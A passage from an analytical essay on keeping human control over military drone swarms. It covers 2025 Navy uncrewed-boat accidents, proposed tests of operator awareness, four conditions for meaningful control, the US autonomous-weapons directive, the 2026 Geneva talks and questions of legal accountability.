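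Drifting for an hour may be tolerable in a closed test area, but a small aircraft can't hover that long on its battery. When it loses contact it has to return, land or continue, and the operator needs to know beforehand which it will do. The OFFSET swarm commander's longest overload came during a network failure, so a broken link may increase an operator's workload just when she can do little with her controls.

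### Three failures with drone boats

The Navy's accidents in 2025 show other ways an operator can be wrong about what the machines are doing. No published account of these accidents mentions a spoken order, but they are relevant because spoken commands would pass through similar links and control software.

On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of a California harbour when the uncrewed boat's engine started. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said the uncrewed boat had received "an inadvertent command", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a malfunction had sent it. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone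 Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the command to a person, which the Navy hadn't confirmed.

The boat accepted a command that was dangerous under tow, whoever or whatever sent it. The Swedish voice system described earlier rejects orders that a drone can't carry out in its current state, but that check wouldn't have blocked this one, because a boat can start its engine under tow. The boat would need a separate "under tow" setting that blocks the command, and someone would have to remember to switch it on. Speech would add another way to send a command by accident, because a microphone can pick up a remark meant for a colleague. The pedal that IMPACT operators pressed while speaking reduces that risk.

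The second accident came a few weeks later, when a boat stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix the stalled boat's software, another uncrewed boat ran into it and rode over its deck, Reuters reported in August 2025. The Maritime Executive, which identified the boats from the video, adds that the moving boat hit a wave just before the collision and appeared to continue on its course.

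The stalled boat was both a fault to diagnose and an obstacle for every other boat nearby. An operator diagnosing the fault can easily forget the obstacle, much as a rescue operator might study drone 2's error message while drone 3 flies towards drone 2. A safer system would mark a stalled vehicle on the others' maps and make them stop or steer round it, without waiting for the operator to notice. The published accounts don't establish who or what was steering the moving boat, so it is unclear whether an operator had a chance to prevent this collision.

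A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. Two other people said DIU had since paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. An orchestrator that works with vehicles from many makers will depend on more connections of this kind.

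A third failure happened in May 2025, when the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that used Anduril's Lattice software. Boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The stationary boats became a hazard to other vessels, although stopping is often a sensible response to an order that software can't accept. Crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force" if nobody corrected the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that Anduril dismissed the coverage of its setbacks as selective negative press from competitors.

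An operator whose boats reject an order needs to know why, and whether repeating it, changing it or taking manual control would help. With a spoken interface, she also needs to know which part of the system rejected it. She can repeat the order if the speech recogniser got her words wrong, but repeating it won't help if the boats have the wrong configuration.

### What the armed forces have measured

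Most public results on how well people command military drones come from older systems, including workload estimates from OFFSET and counts of mouse and voice orders from IMPACT. Neither system used a language model to interpret free speech, so these results can't show how well newer systems work.

The Pentagon has not yet published comparable results from the Orchestrator challenge. To support the claim about workload, it would have to report what it compared the software with, how much training the operators had and how many other people helped them. It would also have to report figures for misunderstood orders alongside any fall in workload, because an operator who never checks what the software has done will have less work.

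Testers could directly measure whether operators wrongly assume they control a drone. They could cut the link to some drones mid-mission, give a new order, then freeze the display and ask the operator which drones have received it and where the others might be. If she says a drone has received the new order when it is still following the old one, the display has failed that part of the test, even if the drone later returns safely.

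## What must an operator be able to do for human control to be real?

If an operator believes that a drone is holding when it is still flying north, she isn't controlling it, whatever her orders say about human control. Most governments agree that people should keep control of armed drones. But phrases such as "human judgment" and "meaningful human control" don't tell an engineer what to build or an inspector what to measure. Testers could check four more specific conditions:

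- The operator knows enough to judge the action. Testers can show her a tractor that the software has labelled as a tank and see whether she objects.
- She has time to use what she knows. They can measure how long a proper check takes and compare it with the time the system allows.
- She can change the outcome. They can have her refuse or recall an action at different moments, including over a poor radio link, and record what the drones do.
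- She has the authority and training to refuse. They can count how often operators refuse, check whether they were right, and find out what happened to them afterwards.

An operator needs all four. Even with ten minutes to think and a working stop button, she can't protect an ambulance she doesn't know is there.

### Approving one action

Suppose the operator at the bridge now has armed drones. Drone 1 sends her a picture of a vehicle it has labelled as armoured, with a request for permission to attack. She needs 12 seconds to study the picture, find the nearest friendly patrol on the map and look for civilians. The vehicle will reach cover in 20 seconds, so she has enough time.

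If three drones request approval at once with the same deadline, the operator needs 36 seconds to check all three requests properly. She can finish checking only one before the deadline, so she can approve all three only by skipping checks. The software still waits for her approval each time, but she no longer has time to make each approval a real decision.

She may also lack information. If she sees only the picture that the detector labelled, she can't find out what is behind the trees. The Patriot crews of 2003 similarly had little evidence against their system's classifications. And if her commander asks her to justify every refusal but never an approval, she will soon learn that approving causes less trouble.

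### Setting limits in advance

The operator can instead set an area, a period and a description of permitted targets, then let the drones choose. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) reports that a Swedish drone selected a target and successfully bombed it, using a map that a person had drawn.

In a system like this, the main human decision comes before the attack. A boundary on a map limits where the drone may strike, but a tractor can be inside it as well as a tank. So the person who draws the boundary has to know what the detector can recognise in that terrain and who is likely to be there.

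An operator may have an hour to study the area before launch, but what she learns goes out of date. Suppose she establishes that no civilians are within 5 kilometres of the area's boundary. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can reach that boundary in five minutes. If the drones are allowed to choose targets for half an hour, her check covers only the first five minutes. After that, civilians depend on the drones' ability to recognise them, or on someone who is still watching the road and can call the drones off.

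If the radio link may fail, the operator can't count on calling the drones off, so each drone needs a time limit that it enforces with its own clock. The operator also needs the authority to reject the whole plan if her commander wants a larger area or a longer period than she can justify.

### The American directive

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012. As of March 2026, its latest revision dated from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days (until 3 September) to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording should check whether it has been replaced.

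The Department of Defense's 2023 policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the revision, noted that the policy never used the phrase "human in the loop". Breaking Defense reported that the revision added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group, but no major new limits.

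Some of the directive's requirements match the four conditions. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. The weapon must keep to the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or request further input. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the directive exempts some types. The directive sets no minimum time for an operator's decision.

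The wording of a spoken order also matters under the directive's definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. "Attack those three tanks" seems to fit the first definition. "Attack any tank that crosses the line" probably fits the second, because the operator hasn't seen the tanks and doesn't know how many will come. The same drones might receive both orders within a minute. Reviewers would therefore have to consider the broadest order the software accepts, even if the manufacturer demonstrates only narrow ones.

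### The talks in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, an expert group under the treaty agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument.

The group described a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this wording is looser than earlier drafts, which required the components to be functionally integrated. The new wording could cover a network in which different sensors and programs contribute to each attack, and states might then have to review the legality of components that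 aren't weapons themselves. An orchestrator could raise this question, because one company's speech software and another's planner may both help direct a third company's armed drone.

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the elements at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said they required control and human judgment, and that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. This resembles the condition that the operator knows enough. But Russia told the meeting that states should decide the forms of control for themselves. Austria said a few delegations had brought major last-minute changes and that the text had lost important paragraphs. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said the references to control didn't require "constant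 direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use.

More than 70 states supported the work on these elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), but the review conference in November failed to start negotiations on a treaty. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how delegates weakened the text through the night of 20 November, partly because Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". They agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as Russia and the United States. Both countries argue that existing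 law is enough, ThePrint reports.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen the same week. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Only the first commitment would clearly require a person to be involved when one small drone decides to attack one truck, because that is a military decision but hardly a major military action.

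China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as quoted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that the agreement Bessent described appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Without a text, nobody can tell whether an operator who approves attacks without time to check them would count as "involved".

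### Who answers for a civil fleet

Civil aviation rules usually start by making somebody responsible. Under Part 107, the US rules that normally limit a pilot to one small drone at a time, every flight has a remote pilot in command, who is directly responsible for it and has final authority over it. That pilot must be able to direct the aircraft well enough to comply with the rules.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a separate set of rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond visual line of sight, where the drone is too far away for the pilot to see. The proposal would place much more responsibility on the organisation. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the whole operation, while flight coordinators would watch the aircraft and step in when necessary. Under the proposed permits, a delivery company could have up to 100 drones active at once and a surveying company up to 25.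 These limits apply to the whole company, so they don't establish how many drones one coordinator can handle.

The European Union's 2019 drone regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot can't intervene. For such flights in its medium-risk "specific" category, the organisation must assign the pilot's duties to people in other ways.

It makes sense to hold the organisation responsible, since it chooses the software and decides how many people are on shift. But naming a responsible supervisor doesn't give a coordinator more time, so the company also has to test how many drones she can handle. A volunteer rescue team should also decide before launch who is responsible for all five drones and who can ground them.

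### Control beforehand or at each use of force

Two sides in the dispute over armed drones could accept all four conditions and still disagree about when a person must meet them. Some governments and military lawyers think design, testing and limits can provide enough control before an attack. A cruise missile may fly for an hour after launch, yet few people would call it uncontrolled. A planner who has studied an area all night may know more about it than a tired operator with 12 seconds to decide. And during a salvo of incoming missiles, a person may not have time to decide on each interception.

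Critics reply that a person normally chooses a cruise missile's target, while a drone searching an area may attack something no person has looked at. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control over the weapon.

Testing can measure how often a detector is wrong, but it can't predict which vehicle will be misclassified. Suppose a detector mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for an armoured one, and 200 civilian vehicles pass through the area. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 18 per cent. A commander can decide beforehand whether to accept that risk, but at that point she can't inspect the misclassified vehicle for signs that it is civilian, such as children in the back.

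Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale, with people able to intervene. In comments on the Geneva draft before its adoption, the ICRC (2026) called the description of these weapons essential and warned against weakening it.

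Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as one attack. A commander who sets the limits for half an hour of strikes across a valley may have judged the attack as a whole if the strikes count as one attack, but she has not judged each attack if every target counts as a separate one. So states could agree to require "human judgment over each attack" and still mean very different things by it.

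The case for advance limits is strongest when civilians are unlikely to enter the area, only armed forces use the type of object under attack, and the permission expires before the commander's information goes out of date. The case is much weaker on a busy road. A rushed approval there might be no better than a good set of limits, but the commander could fly fewer drones so that the operator has time to check each target.

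### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a system fails, people may blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator instead protects the reputation of the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame.

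One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood what was happening and received much of the blame. A premature "Holding" label on a drone display could mislead an operator in the same way.

One reply is that operators sometimes do have control and fail to use it. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. US investigators found that the safety driver was distracted by her phone, and also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and failing to address automation complacency. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish's argument helps explain why that result seems one-sided, but it doesn't show that the driver did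 nothing wrong.

Another reply is that protecting operators needn't remove accountability, because the law can also hold commanders, companies and states responsible. That is true in principle, but investigators have to trace a decision through several organisations. Finding the person who pressed "approve" is much easier, as the Army board's proposed reprimand for the Patriot director suggests.

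The four conditions offer a fairer way to divide responsibility. An operator who had a clear picture of the situation, enough time, a working stop command and the authority to use it should be held responsible for failing to use them. If she had only six seconds and a misleading label, investigators should look first at the people who designed the system, tested it and decided how many drones she would supervise. Records of what was on her screen, and when, would help investigators determine whether she had a real chance to intervene.

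### Can a sentence carry a legal judgment?

An operator can say "Keep the enemy off the bridge until 15:00" in three seconds. Carrying out that order under the law of armed conflict requires much more judgment. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Soldiers who receive the order are supposed to apply these rules themselves, but software can apply only the rules and approximations that somebody has given it.

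The operator can put some of her judgment into a narrower order, such as "Attack only tanks north of the river, no more than two, none within 300 metres of a house, and stop at 15:00." The software can display each limit for her to check and make the drones obey it, provided they can recognise tanks and houses. But if the parser drops the words about houses, the order will still look complete and may permit an unlawful attack.

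"Avoid civilian casualties" is harder to translate. The software might turn it into a minimum distance from buildings. If the operator doesn't choose that distance, a designer has already made part of the legal judgment without knowing the town or why the bridge matters.

Even a precise order can become wrong as the situation changes. Destroying the first tank might save the bridge. If the enemy then starts to withdraw, destroying another may gain little, and a risk to a family in a nearby farmhouse that was acceptable ten minutes earlier may now be excessive. The law also forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering. A tank crew may climb out with their hands up at 14:50, when the drones are still permitted to attack for another ten minutes. Either someone who can call off the attack has to be watching, or the drones have to recognise the surrender and stop.
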